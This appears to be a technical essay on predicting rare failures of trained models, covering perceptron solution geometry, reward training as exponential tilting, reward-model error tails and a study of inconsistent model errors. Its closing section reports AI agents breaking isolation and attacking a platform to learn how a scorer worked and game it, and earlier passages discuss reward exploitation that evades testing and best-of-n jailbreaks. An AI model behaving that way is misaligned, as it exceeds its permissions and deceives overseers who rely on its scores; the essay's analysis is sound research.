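A failure can be rare in every trained model and still have a probability that hardly varies between training runs. If this probability or its logarithm self-averages across training runs, a theory of typical behaviour could in principle predict it without studying rare training runs.

The high-temperature perceptron is an example. Let Z_A be the part of the partition function that comes from students with some property A, such as a high error. The probability that a student drawn from the Gibbs distribution has this property is p = Z_A/Z, so

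log p = log Z_A − log Z.

If both logarithms, divided by N, self-average, then so does (1/N) log p. At αβ = 1.9, the earlier formula gives log p ≈ −0.058N for the second peak, where the error is 26%. With 1,000 weights, p is around 10^−25, and almost every training set gives the same exponent. However, p is the probability under the Gibbs distribution, and bad students could be far more common if training runs get stuck near the second peak.

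For spin glasses, *Parisi formula and large deviations for mean-field spin glasses with Mattis interactions* (2026) proves a large-deviation principle for an order parameter such as the alignment of the spins with a given pattern. The principle is quenched, meaning it concerns the probability of an unusual alignment within a sample whose couplings are already fixed. Its rate function is the same for nearly every sample. Stojnic (2025), in *Fully lifted blirp interpolation*, develops a more general method for atypical features of random structures, including local entropy.

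Wide random networks are an example where p itself self-averages. If we fix the hidden layer of the one-layer network and redraw only its output weights, the chance that the output exceeds 3.36 depends on the hidden layer only through v, which concentrates as the network widens. At widths of 10,000 and one million, this chance is about one in a million, but it varies across hidden layers by about 26% at the smaller width and by less than 3% at the larger. With only 100 neurons, it commonly varies by a factor of ten or more.

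If only log p self-averages, the prediction may be of limited use, because p itself can still vary widely between training runs. Suppose that across training runs log p has a mean of −N/100 and a variance of N/100. At N = 1,400, a typical p is about one in a million, and one standard deviation changes it by a factor of 42. At N = 10,000, the relative variance of log p is down from 7% to 1%, but one standard deviation changes p by a factor of 22,000. To predict p within a factor of two or three, the standard deviation of log p must be at most about one, however small it is compared with the mean.

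The typical p also excludes rare bad training runs. In the earlier case where one run in a million produces a file-deleting model, the typical p is zero but the average is one in a million. A company that releases one model may care mostly about the typical value, while a regulator overseeing thousands of models also needs to know about the exceptions. Calculating E[p^n] at different values of n would cover both, as E[Z^n] does for the partition function. But nobody yet has a theory for calculating E[p^n] for a specific behaviour of a trained language model.

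The theorems above don't establish whether p or log p self-averages in language models. They concern losses, weights, order parameters or the outputs of untrained networks, and none covers an event such as a model writing a convincing phishing email. The repeated-sampling experiments of Angell and colleagues don't show this either, because they compared models from different developers, not repeated runs of one training method. Self-averaging fails in some simple learning systems, for example when phases coexist, and it could fail for p as well.

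An experiment could test this by training perhaps 20 copies of a model at each of several sizes, each with a different random seed and sample of training data, and measuring how widely log p varies at each size. For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, measuring each p to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about two billion answers per size. Behaviours that occur once in a thousand answers would require far fewer, but even if the spread shrinks with size for them, it might not for rarer behaviours.

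## Do learning algorithms end up at typical solutions?

Most of the calculations so far describe a network drawn at random, either from all networks or from those that fit the training data. A training algorithm doesn't draw networks this way, so it may reliably produce a kind of network that a random draw almost never would. This happens with the binary perceptron, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Simple algorithms quickly find solutions that differ from almost all the others, even though physicists' calculations of what typical solutions look like suggested that finding any solution should be extremely hard.

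### Solutions with no neighbours

The standard version of the problem has no teacher. Each of αN random input patterns has a random label, and a solution is any set of weights that reproduces every label. A given set of weights gets each label right with probability one half, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−αN), which is less than one when α is above 1.

Solutions typically run out earlier than that. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to put the limit, called the capacity, at α = 0.833. The average number of solutions is misleading here, as the average was for the surviving students. With 1,000 weights and α = 0.9, it is still about 10^30, although a typical set of patterns has no solution. Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that mathematicians took more than three decades to prove Krauth and Mézard's value.

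Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that solutions lie far apart. Huang, Wong and Kabashima made this prediction more precise in 2013, concluding that a typical solution is isolated, meaning that every other solution differs from it in at least a number of weights proportional to N. Such a solution is also called frozen, because changing any small fraction of its weights gives at least one pattern the wrong label.

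The teacher–student version shows why. Suppose a teacher with 10,000 binary weights labels 4,000 random examples. A student that differs from the teacher in one weight disagrees with it on 0.64% of inputs, so it gets about 25 examples wrong on average. The chance that it gets them all right is about 8 × 10^−12. There are only 10,000 such students, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than one in ten million. About 10^33 students differ from the teacher in one to ten weights, but the chance that any of them fits all the examples is still only about 1%.

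Changing one weight alters so many labels because every weight affects every pattern. The perceptron's weighted sum for a pattern is usually of order √N, and changing one weight moves it by about 2. If the number of patterns is proportional to N, roughly √N of them have sums close enough to zero for this to change their label.

The binary perceptron's solutions are far apart at every α, which seemed to imply that search would fail. An algorithm that improves its weights a few at a time gets no signal that it is approaching an isolated solution. Perkins and Xu (2021) explain in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* that, in several other random problems, known efficient algorithms fail at about the point where the solutions break up into distant clusters, so one might guess that finding a solution for the binary perceptron is always hard. Standard Monte Carlo search, which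 makes small random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, does get stuck.

### Algorithms that succeeded anyway

In 2006, Braunstein and Zecchina reported experiments in which an algorithm based on belief propagation solved large binary perceptrons. Belief propagation repeatedly updates an estimate of how likely each weight is to be +1 across all the solutions. Their version also pushes each weight towards its currently more likely value until all the weights settle.

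*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristic algorithms of this general type. Their running times grow almost in proportion to problem size. One of them, SBPI, is simple enough that its inventors proposed it as a model of learning in the brain. It processes one pattern at a time, gives each weight a small number of internal states, and updates each weight using only locally available information.

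Researchers have made some progress, though slower, on algorithms that provably work. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two that work when α is small. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) reports a better one, by Jo and Lee, which fixes the weights one at a time.

| Method | Works up to about α = | Basis |
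|---|---|---|
| Majority voting in several stages | 0.005 | Proof |
| Balancing vectors by choosing signs | 0.1 | Proof |
| Fixing the weights one at a time | 0.327 | Proof |
| SBPI, and a further simplification of it | 0.69 | Experiment |
| Reinforced belief propagation | 0.74 | Experiment |
| Reinforced max-sum, a close relative | 0.75 | Experiment |
| Any method (the capacity) | 0.833 | Proof |

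Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues examined the kind of solutions the fast algorithms were finding by starting random walks from SBPI solutions for perceptrons with 1,001 weights at α = 0.4. At each step they changed one weight at random and kept the change only if it led to another solution. These walks reached distances proportional to N, whereas a walk from an isolated solution could not take one step. For perceptrons with 10,001 weights, they used belief propagation to estimate how many solutions lie at each distance from an SBPI solution. Both methods found far more nearby solutions than the theory predicted for a typical solution.

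They ran a similar comparison in the teacher–student version, with 1,001 weights and α = 0.5. Belief propagation's count of solutions around the teacher agreed with the theory of typical solutions, but its count around a solution found by SBPI didn't. So the theory was right about typical solutions, and SBPI was finding atypical ones.

### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

The standard calculation gives every solution the same weight, so the most numerous kind determines the result. Baldassi and colleagues instead gave more weight to solutions with many others around them. Let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from the solution W in exactly dN weights. They studied the sum

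Z(d, y) = Σ 𝒩(W, d)^y,

which runs over all solutions W. The corresponding free energy per weight is F(d, y) = −log Z(d, y)/(Ny). With y = 1, each solution counts in proportion to the number of others at distance d. As y increases, the sum depends more and more on the solutions with the most crowded surroundings.

The local entropy of W is s = (1/N) log 𝒩(W, d), so each solution has weight exp(yNs). This is exponential tilting with local entropy as the score. Suppose that about exp(N c(s)) solutions have local entropy s. Together they contribute exp(N[c(s) + ys]) to the sum, so for large N

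(1/N) log Z(d, y) = max over s of [c(s) + ys].

This has the same form as the Legendre transform in Cramér's theorem, and we can find both unknowns the same way. The slope of the left-hand side with respect to y is the local entropy s of the solutions that dominate the sum. Subtracting y times this slope from the left-hand side leaves c(s), which gives the number of such solutions.

Suppose that a perceptron with 1,000 weights has exp(400) ordinary solutions, each with exp(10) others at some distance d, about 22,000. It also has exp(100) solutions in a dense region, each with exp(60) others at that distance, about 10^26. Only one solution in 10^130 is in the dense region, so a calculation with equal weights misses it completely. With y = 1, the ordinary solutions still dominate the sum, by exp(410) to exp(160). The two kinds contribute equally at y = 6, and by y = 7 the dense region dominates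 by exp(520) to exp(470), a factor of about 5 × 10^21. (A solution with no others at distance d has zero weight for any positive y.)

Baldassi and colleagues calculated the typical value of log Z(d, y) with the replica method, which required solving for 13 order parameters. They raised y until c(s) fell to zero. At higher y, the formula describes solutions whose expected number is less than one.

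They found that the local entropy around a typical solution is never positive when d is small enough, because no other solutions are that close. It is positive at every small d around the solutions selected by the largest allowed y. With 1,000 weights and d = 0.01, for example, a local entropy of 0.03 around a solution would mean that about 10^13 other solutions differ from it in exactly ten weights.

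The calculated values of the local entropy are close to the maximum, which it would reach if every set of weights were a solution. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to change ten weights out of 1,000, and near the centre of a dense region most of these changes should leave the labels intact. According to the calculation, such regions exist at every α below the capacity but shrink as α approaches it.

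At α = 0.4, the estimates from belief propagation with 10,001 weights were somewhat below the theoretical curve. Baldassi and colleagues expected this, because the theoretical curve uses the best central solution for each distance, while the experiment used the same one for all distances. The random walks gave lower counts because they could reach only solutions connected by single changes.

The calculation also suggests why the algorithms fail before α reaches the capacity. Up to about α = 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance, which may mean that the dense regions belong to one huge connected structure. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that above 0.77 this structure breaks up and the dense regions become hard to reach. This fits with the best of the four algorithms failing at about 0.75. But the calculation is least reliable near the supposed break, because it assumes replica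 symmetry and some of its results above 0.77 are geometrically impossible.

### The rare solutions were better

In the teacher–student version, we can also measure how well a solution predicts new labels. Baldassi and colleagues calculated that solutions in the dense regions have a lower generalisation error than typical solutions. They ran SBPI on 100 problems at each value of α, using perceptrons with 10,001 weights, and the measured errors closely followed the calculated curve for the dense regions.

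Researchers could therefore use statistical mechanics to predict SBPI's performance, once they had chosen the right distribution over solutions. A uniform draw would almost never pick a solution from the dense regions, but SBPI finds one almost every time. The generalisation error of these solutions is just as predictable as that of typical ones.

Baldassi and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with several layers of binary weights, which they trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. A network with around ten million weights fitted all the training images and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. As they moved away from a trained solution through other solutions, the error on new images rose and the solutions became less dense.

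The weighting also led to a new algorithm, entropy-driven Monte Carlo, which makes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them according to the local entropy, estimated by belief propagation. Baldassi and colleagues ran it on 100 problems at α = 0.3, with 201 to 1,601 weights, and the number of steps grew only as about N^1.2. Ordinary simulated annealing, a form of Monte Carlo search that accepts bad changes less and less often as it runs, often got stuck on the same kind of problem. The new algorithm also succeeded on a logical satisfiability problem on which simulated annealing is known to fail. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than its fit to the earlier algorithms.

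Scardecchia found something similar in random recurrent networks, where the solutions are the network's fixed points. Once each neuron's connection to itself is strong enough, rare dense clusters of fixed points appear alongside the isolated ones. Algorithms that search for high local entropy can reach these clusters, and the network's own dynamics can reach them too if the self-connections are even stronger.

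### Proofs for the symmetric model

The 2015 calculation was not a proof, and the binary perceptron is difficult to analyse rigorously. Mathematicians made faster progress with the symmetric binary perceptron, which Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in 2019. This model requires the weighted sum for every pattern to lie between −κ√N and +κ√N, whereas the original, asymmetric model requires the sum to be at least κ√N. When κ = 0, the original requirement is the ordinary rule that the sum must have the correct sign.

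In the symmetric model, reversing the sign of every weight in a solution gives another solution. This symmetry keeps the number of solutions for a typical set of patterns close to its average, so the large gap between annealed and quenched averages disappears. Perkins and Xu proved that the logarithm of the number of solutions differs from its predicted value by only about log N. Their proof assumes that an explicit function has the shape it appears to have when plotted.

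They used this to show that almost all solutions are isolated. They chose a random set of weights, then drew patterns that it satisfies. A counting argument like the one for the teacher shows that the chosen solution is isolated. This procedure favours sets of patterns with many solutions, but in the symmetric model no typical set has far fewer than average. So anything extremely unlikely under the procedure is also unlikely for a random solution to a typical set of patterns.

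Evidence for dense regions in the symmetric model was at first less rigorous. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, repeated the replica calculation and again found dense regions. For κ = 1, the capacity was 1.815 and the dense regions appeared to break up near 1.58. Their proof, which relied on a numerical step, established only the much weaker result that when α is small, there are exponentially many pairs of solutions at any given distance proportional to N.

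In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) studied solutions that satisfy the constraints with room to spare. A set of weights that also meets a stricter limit κ₀ is rare among the solutions for κ, but it can change somewhat and still be a solution for κ. For small α, Barbier et al. derived a formula for the number of solutions around such a set, and the derivation is rigorous apart from an assumption about how the entropy concentrates.

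They then analysed the formula numerically, taking the strictest κ₀ for which solutions exist. When κ is above about 1.429√(α/log(1/α)), the number of solutions rises steadily with distance from the central one. When κ is below about 1.239√(α/log(1/α)), there are no solutions over a range of distances. At α = 0.01, these thresholds are κ = 0.067 and 0.058, while solutions exist for κ as small as about 10^−30. If solutions are easy to find only when local entropy rises steadily, they are hard to find in nearly all of this range. Nobody has proved that they are hard to find there, and the best algorithm proven to work needs a κ larger than the first threshold by a factor that grows slowly as α shrinks.

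Barbier and colleagues also explain why standard replica calculations had missed the rare clusters, even though the equations were correct. These calculations contain a parameter that controls how much weight large clusters receive. Its value for typical behaviour always lies between 0 and 1, so researchers had not looked for solutions of the equations far above 1, where the rare clusters appear.

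### Proofs that cover the original model

*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proved that a wide connected cluster exists in both models when α is small enough. Within a cluster, you can get from any solution to any other by changing one weight at a time, and every set of weights along the way is also a solution. The cluster in the symmetric model contains two solutions that differ in all N weights, while the one in the asymmetric model contains two that differ in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, where ε can be as small as we like if α is small enough.

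They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in about N² steps. It sets most of the weights arbitrarily and identifies the patterns whose sums are furthest from acceptable. It then sets each weight in the next block by majority vote over these patterns, and repeats this with fewer patterns and smaller blocks until every constraint holds.

When Abbe and colleagues published this result, nobody had proved that solutions in the wide cluster are rare in the asymmetric model. The method that worked for the symmetric model fails here because a typical set of patterns has exponentially fewer solutions than the average. In October 2026, Gong and Li proved this rarity for both models at every positive α. With probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N), at most a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have any other solution within distance δN. The positive constants c and δ depend on α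 and the model, but not on N.

Gong and Li's proof avoids calculating how the number of solutions varies. They draw the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution, which makes the number of patterns that exclude one group of weight settings independent of the number that exclude any other. Each pattern can only remove solutions. So if a second set of weights near a solution is also a solution, the total number of solutions is, if anything, larger than otherwise expected, and the pair makes up a smaller share of the total. This limits the share of solutions with close neighbours. Gong and Li say that the idea of using Poisson randomness this way came from the language model GPT-6, and that they checked all the mathematics and wrote the final proof themselves.

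Every solution in a cluster of two or more has a neighbour, so all such clusters together contain at most a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions. The share of solutions with exponentially many others within distance δN is even smaller and falls exponentially in N, which agrees with the 2015 prediction that dense regions are exponentially rare.

Gong and colleagues examined whether an algorithm could still find isolated solutions. They considered stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. If a stable algorithm reliably found an isolated solution, its answer after a slight change to the patterns would also be isolated and close to the old one. The changed patterns would then almost always have exactly one solution near the old answer. They showed that the number of solutions there can't be so predictable. A stable algorithm therefore finds an isolated solution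 with probability at most about 0.842, and if it almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one.

Combining the two results, Gong and Li conclude that in the asymmetric model with Gaussian patterns, any stable algorithm that almost always succeeds must almost always return one of the rare solutions that have neighbours. This result covers the algorithm that uses majority voting in several stages. For SBPI and the other fast heuristics, the main evidence still comes from the simulations.

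Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for algorithms that fix the weights one at a time. The chance that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution goes to zero at every α, in both models, however much computing time it uses. At each step, the algorithm reads the inputs that one weight multiplies across all the patterns, then chooses that weight's sign and can't change it later. Two solutions that differ only in the last few weights are close together, so neither is isolated. Once only those weights remain, the signs already chosen can therefore lead to at most one isolated solution. To reach it, the algorithm would have to choose each remaining sign correctly before reading the inputs for later weights.

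### What counting solutions can tell us

Even if most networks that fit the training data have some property, training may be unlikely to produce a network with that property, because it need not pick each solution with equal probability. In the binary perceptron, for example, almost all solutions are isolated, but a stable algorithm that reliably finds solutions will almost never find an isolated one.

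Arguments about dangerous networks have the same gap. A proof that only one in 10^130 of the networks that fit the data is dangerous, or that most of them are, would not establish which kind training will produce. We also need to know how strongly training favours one kind over the other.

Even a mild preference can be enough, because its effect multiplies across the weights. In the example with 1,000 weights, a preference of exp(300) to one cancels the rarity of the dense solutions, which is a factor of only 1.35 for each weight.

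Counting is still informative, however. Local entropy counts a solution's neighbours, and it predicts SBPI's generalisation error well. The recent proofs also show that a general property of an algorithm, such as stability, is sometimes enough to rule out almost all solutions as its output. But they don't identify which of the remaining solutions it will return. For example, a solution with a single neighbour within distance δN would satisfy Gong and Li's theorem, and so would one at the centre of a dense region.

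This example supports only limited conclusions. Baldassi and colleagues found the right weighting nine years after Braunstein and Zecchina reported that an algorithm worked. Baldassi's group already knew from experiments that the algorithm's solutions had many neighbours, and they did not derive the weighting from the rules of any algorithm. Someone studying an event that has never occurred would have no such experiments to suggest which rare networks to look for.

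The rare solutions also predicted new labels better than typical ones, and they tolerated changes to their weights. Nothing in the model suggests that harmful networks would have the same advantages, so this result is not evidence that training tends to find harmful networks.

The model is also very simple, with one layer, random patterns and two possible values for each weight. If a network with continuous weights classifies every training example correctly with some margin, it will still classify them correctly after any small enough change to the weights, so its solutions can't be isolated in the same sense. The experiments on handwritten digits suggest that dense regions matter in larger networks too, but those networks also had binary weights.

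Local entropy would in any case be of limited use for predicting rare failures, because it depends only on which sets of weights fit the training patterns. Like the average loss, it can miss a failure that occurs on one input in a million. Training that rewards particular behaviour, by contrast, favours networks by a score that depends directly on what they do.

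## When does optimisation make a rare behaviour common?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward function is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. An answer that the base model gives once in a million tries can become the usual answer after training if it scores well enough.

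### Reward training as tilting

If training maximised the reward alone, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Training then maximises

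J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, r(y) is the reward for an answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

We can find the best π by writing down a candidate,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into J gives

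J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every π, and the second lowers J unless π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

The optimum is the base model exponentially tilted by the reward, with k = 1/β. Reward training applies to a real model the same tilting that the proof of Cramér's theorem uses as a mathematical device to make a rare event typical. If one answer earns one more unit of reward than another, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Dorman and colleagues note that RLHF shares this kind of objective with methods for sampling rare events. The derivation also works when y is a whole sequence of steps by an AI agent, which is the case *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) covers.

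### How much a tilt changes the tail

Suppose the reward for the base model's answers follows a standard normal distribution, and an answer is harmful if its reward exceeds 4. The base model gives a harmful answer with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 32,000 tries. Tilting multiplies the density exp(−r²/2) by exp(kr), which produces a normal distribution with mean k and the same variance. The KL divergence from the base model is k²/2.

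Harm usually differs from reward, so suppose each answer also has a harm score, which is standard normal under the base model and has a correlation of 0.5 with the reward. The tilt depends only on the reward, so it doesn't change the distribution of harm scores among answers with the same reward. Raising the mean reward by k therefore raises the mean harm score by k/2.

| β | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that reward exceeds 4 | Chance that harm score exceeds 4 |
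|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 4.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 2.3% |

At 8 nats, an answer has an even chance of a reward above 4, and a harm score above 4 is about 700 times as likely as in the base model. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, the same training would make such a harm score about 30,000 times rarer than in the base model, at one in a billion. With no correlation, training wouldn't change its probability. The base model's failure rate is the same in all three cases, so a developer who knew only that rate couldn't tell whether training would make the failure common or nearly eliminate it.

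For any harmful event with base probability p, the tilted probability is

p\* = p × (average of exp(r/β) over harmful answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over all answers).

The exponential gives most of the weight to the best-rewarded harmful answers, so a reward function that scores harmful answers badly on average can still make harm more common if a few of them score extremely well.

In this example the mean reward equals the square root of twice the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues report that an earlier RLHF experiment found much the same relation, with reward growing roughly as the square root of the divergence, and they say their theory doesn't yet explain it. The normal distribution reproduces this relation, but that is weak evidence about rewards of 4 or more, because the relation depends mostly on the middle of the distribution.

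A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against a rare event. Raising an event's probability from p to q takes the least divergence when everything else stays in proportion, and the amount is then the KL divergence between a q chance and a p chance. Raising the event in the table to an even chance this way takes 4.5 nats instead of 8. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% takes only 0.08 nats, because 99% of the model's answers barely change. Two models can therefore be very close in KL divergence even though one fails 10,000 times as often as the other.

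### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling optimises without training. A program draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 1/p, or about 32,000 in this example, the chance that at least one answer has a reward above 4 is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 63%.

Researchers had widely used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence between the selected answer and the base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long texts. For n = 1/p in the earlier example, it implies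 that the divergence is at most 9.4 nats.

Best-of-n sampling is slightly less efficient than tilting here. With 8 nats, it can choose among about 8,100 answers, which gives a 23% chance of a reward above 4, compared with 50% for the tilt. But unlike tilting, it is guaranteed to multiply the probability of any event by at most n, because an answer can win only if it is one of the n draws. If the base model does something harmful once in a million answers, the best of 20 answers is harmful at most 20 times in a million, whatever the reward function. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers use best-of-n as a jailbreak, and this limit gives little protection against an attacker who can draw a million answers.

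Reward training can reach the tail without drawing so many answers at once. In the example, once the mean reward has risen to 2, about one answer in 44 exceeds 4, so such answers are soon sampled and reinforced. This works because slightly better answers lead gradually to the extreme ones. Suppose instead that the reward is flat except for one trick with a probability of one in a billion. A training run that samples a million answers has a 0.1% chance of producing the trick, and training can't reinforce an answer that is never sampled. The formula for π\* would still give the trick a large probability if its reward were high enough, but the formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop far short of that.

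Developers may also rely little on the penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training when the divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

We can write a learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty keeps optimisation from exploiting X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

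If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are models with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base model as small as you like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers has a reward of at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. Because their total probability is small, the change adds very little KL divergence.

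For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1, as with the incident losses earlier. Raising the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and takes 0.15 nats. Raising the share with errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 15, but takes only 0.0003 nats. If the error were standard normal, raising its average by 15 would take 112.5 nats.

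The quality of the answers hardly changes in either case, since nearly all of them are the same as before and the few extra ones are rewarded because of error. The second model would also look safe in most tests, because it exploits the error only once in 100,000 answers. A set of 10,000 random tests would have a 90% chance of missing this behaviour, even though it is ten trillion times as common as in the base model.

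A heavy-tailed distribution can't be tilted upwards, so π\* doesn't exist for such a reward. The objective J has no maximum, and training can in principle keep raising it forever. Kwa and colleagues stress that their low-divergence models are only one of many families that score well. They expect training to more often send both the reward and the divergence towards infinity, in which case quality might still improve. If a developer caps the divergence, they think quality would probably end up close to the base model's.

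The result is much better with light tails. A limit on KL divergence then limits the average reward. If V and X are also independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. For example, when both are standard normal, a tilt of k raises the average of each by k, so half of the increase in reward is an increase in quality.

Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy the tails are. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality V is standard normal and the error is zero, except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. But almost every answer with a very high reward has a large error, which is only possible when V is between −1 and 1, so the average quality of these answers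 stays below 1 however high the reward.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was useless for the kind of exploitation their theorem describes.

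The evidence is therefore against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, at least in the part of the tail that the tests reached. But 30,000 samples would almost certainly miss a region with a probability of one in a billion, which is where the exploitation took place in the power-law example. The search went further into the tail but covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. (Strictly, a finite set of texts can't have a heavy-tailed reward, so what matters is whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.)

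In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that too much optimisation against a reward model lowers true quality. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality wouldn't cause this, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a trading program would get the same reward for an enormous gain as for one that just reaches the cap.

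### Are the failures of current models random or systematic?

If optimisation causes a failure, we would expect the failure to be consistent, since training favours whatever earns the reward. Failures that come from noise should vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind dominates. They asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

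error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average response, and variance is the scatter of its responses around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. On all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher where the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. To check that this wasn't only because harder questions need more reasoning, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate,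 but their errors were less consistent.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that descends a simple mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

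Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They make an exception for badly chosen rewards. If a model becomes very good at maximising a reward that differs from what its developers intended, noise will shrink and most of the remaining error will come from that difference. Their result is therefore compatible with the tilting argument, and it leads them to give more priority to research on reward errors.

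The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is, and that the paper leaves out models that hide their goals. In the essay's discussion, “Hot Mess” authors replied that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. They agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts. They still defended the link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors.

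*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what causes that link. Perhaps a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model was answering, and the comparison within questions doesn't rule this out. Another essay, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

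The measure has a more basic limitation for rare failures. Suppose a model fails a pass-or-fail test on a fraction q of attempts. With the squared error that Hägele and colleagues used for software tests, bias² is q² and variance is q(1−q), so the error is q and the error-incoherence is 1−q. A failure that happens once in a million attempts therefore scores 0.999999, whether it is a random slip or a carefully executed plan. The coding assistant that deletes files on one request in a million gets this score if every request carries the same risk. If it always deletes files on certain odd requests, the score is 0 on those requests, but a tester can measure that only after finding one of them. We therefore can't conclude from a high score that a rare failure is harmless confusion.

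### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Some recent tests found dangerous behaviour that wasn't rare. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated without permission, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

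The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score. We would expect this kind of behaviour if training had rewarded high scores too strongly, but the incident alone doesn't establish that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation would need to check how often similar incidents occurred during training, and would ideally also remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

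We also can't treat the 700 agents as 700 independent failures, because one agent set up the shared channel and the others influenced each other through it. Well over half of the agents that used the channel joined the attack, but they were at most about 3.5% of all the agents launched. An estimate of how often a single isolated agent misbehaves would not have accounted for the agents' influence on each other, just as the independent-trials formula doesn't account for a trigger that determines the outcome of many trials at once.

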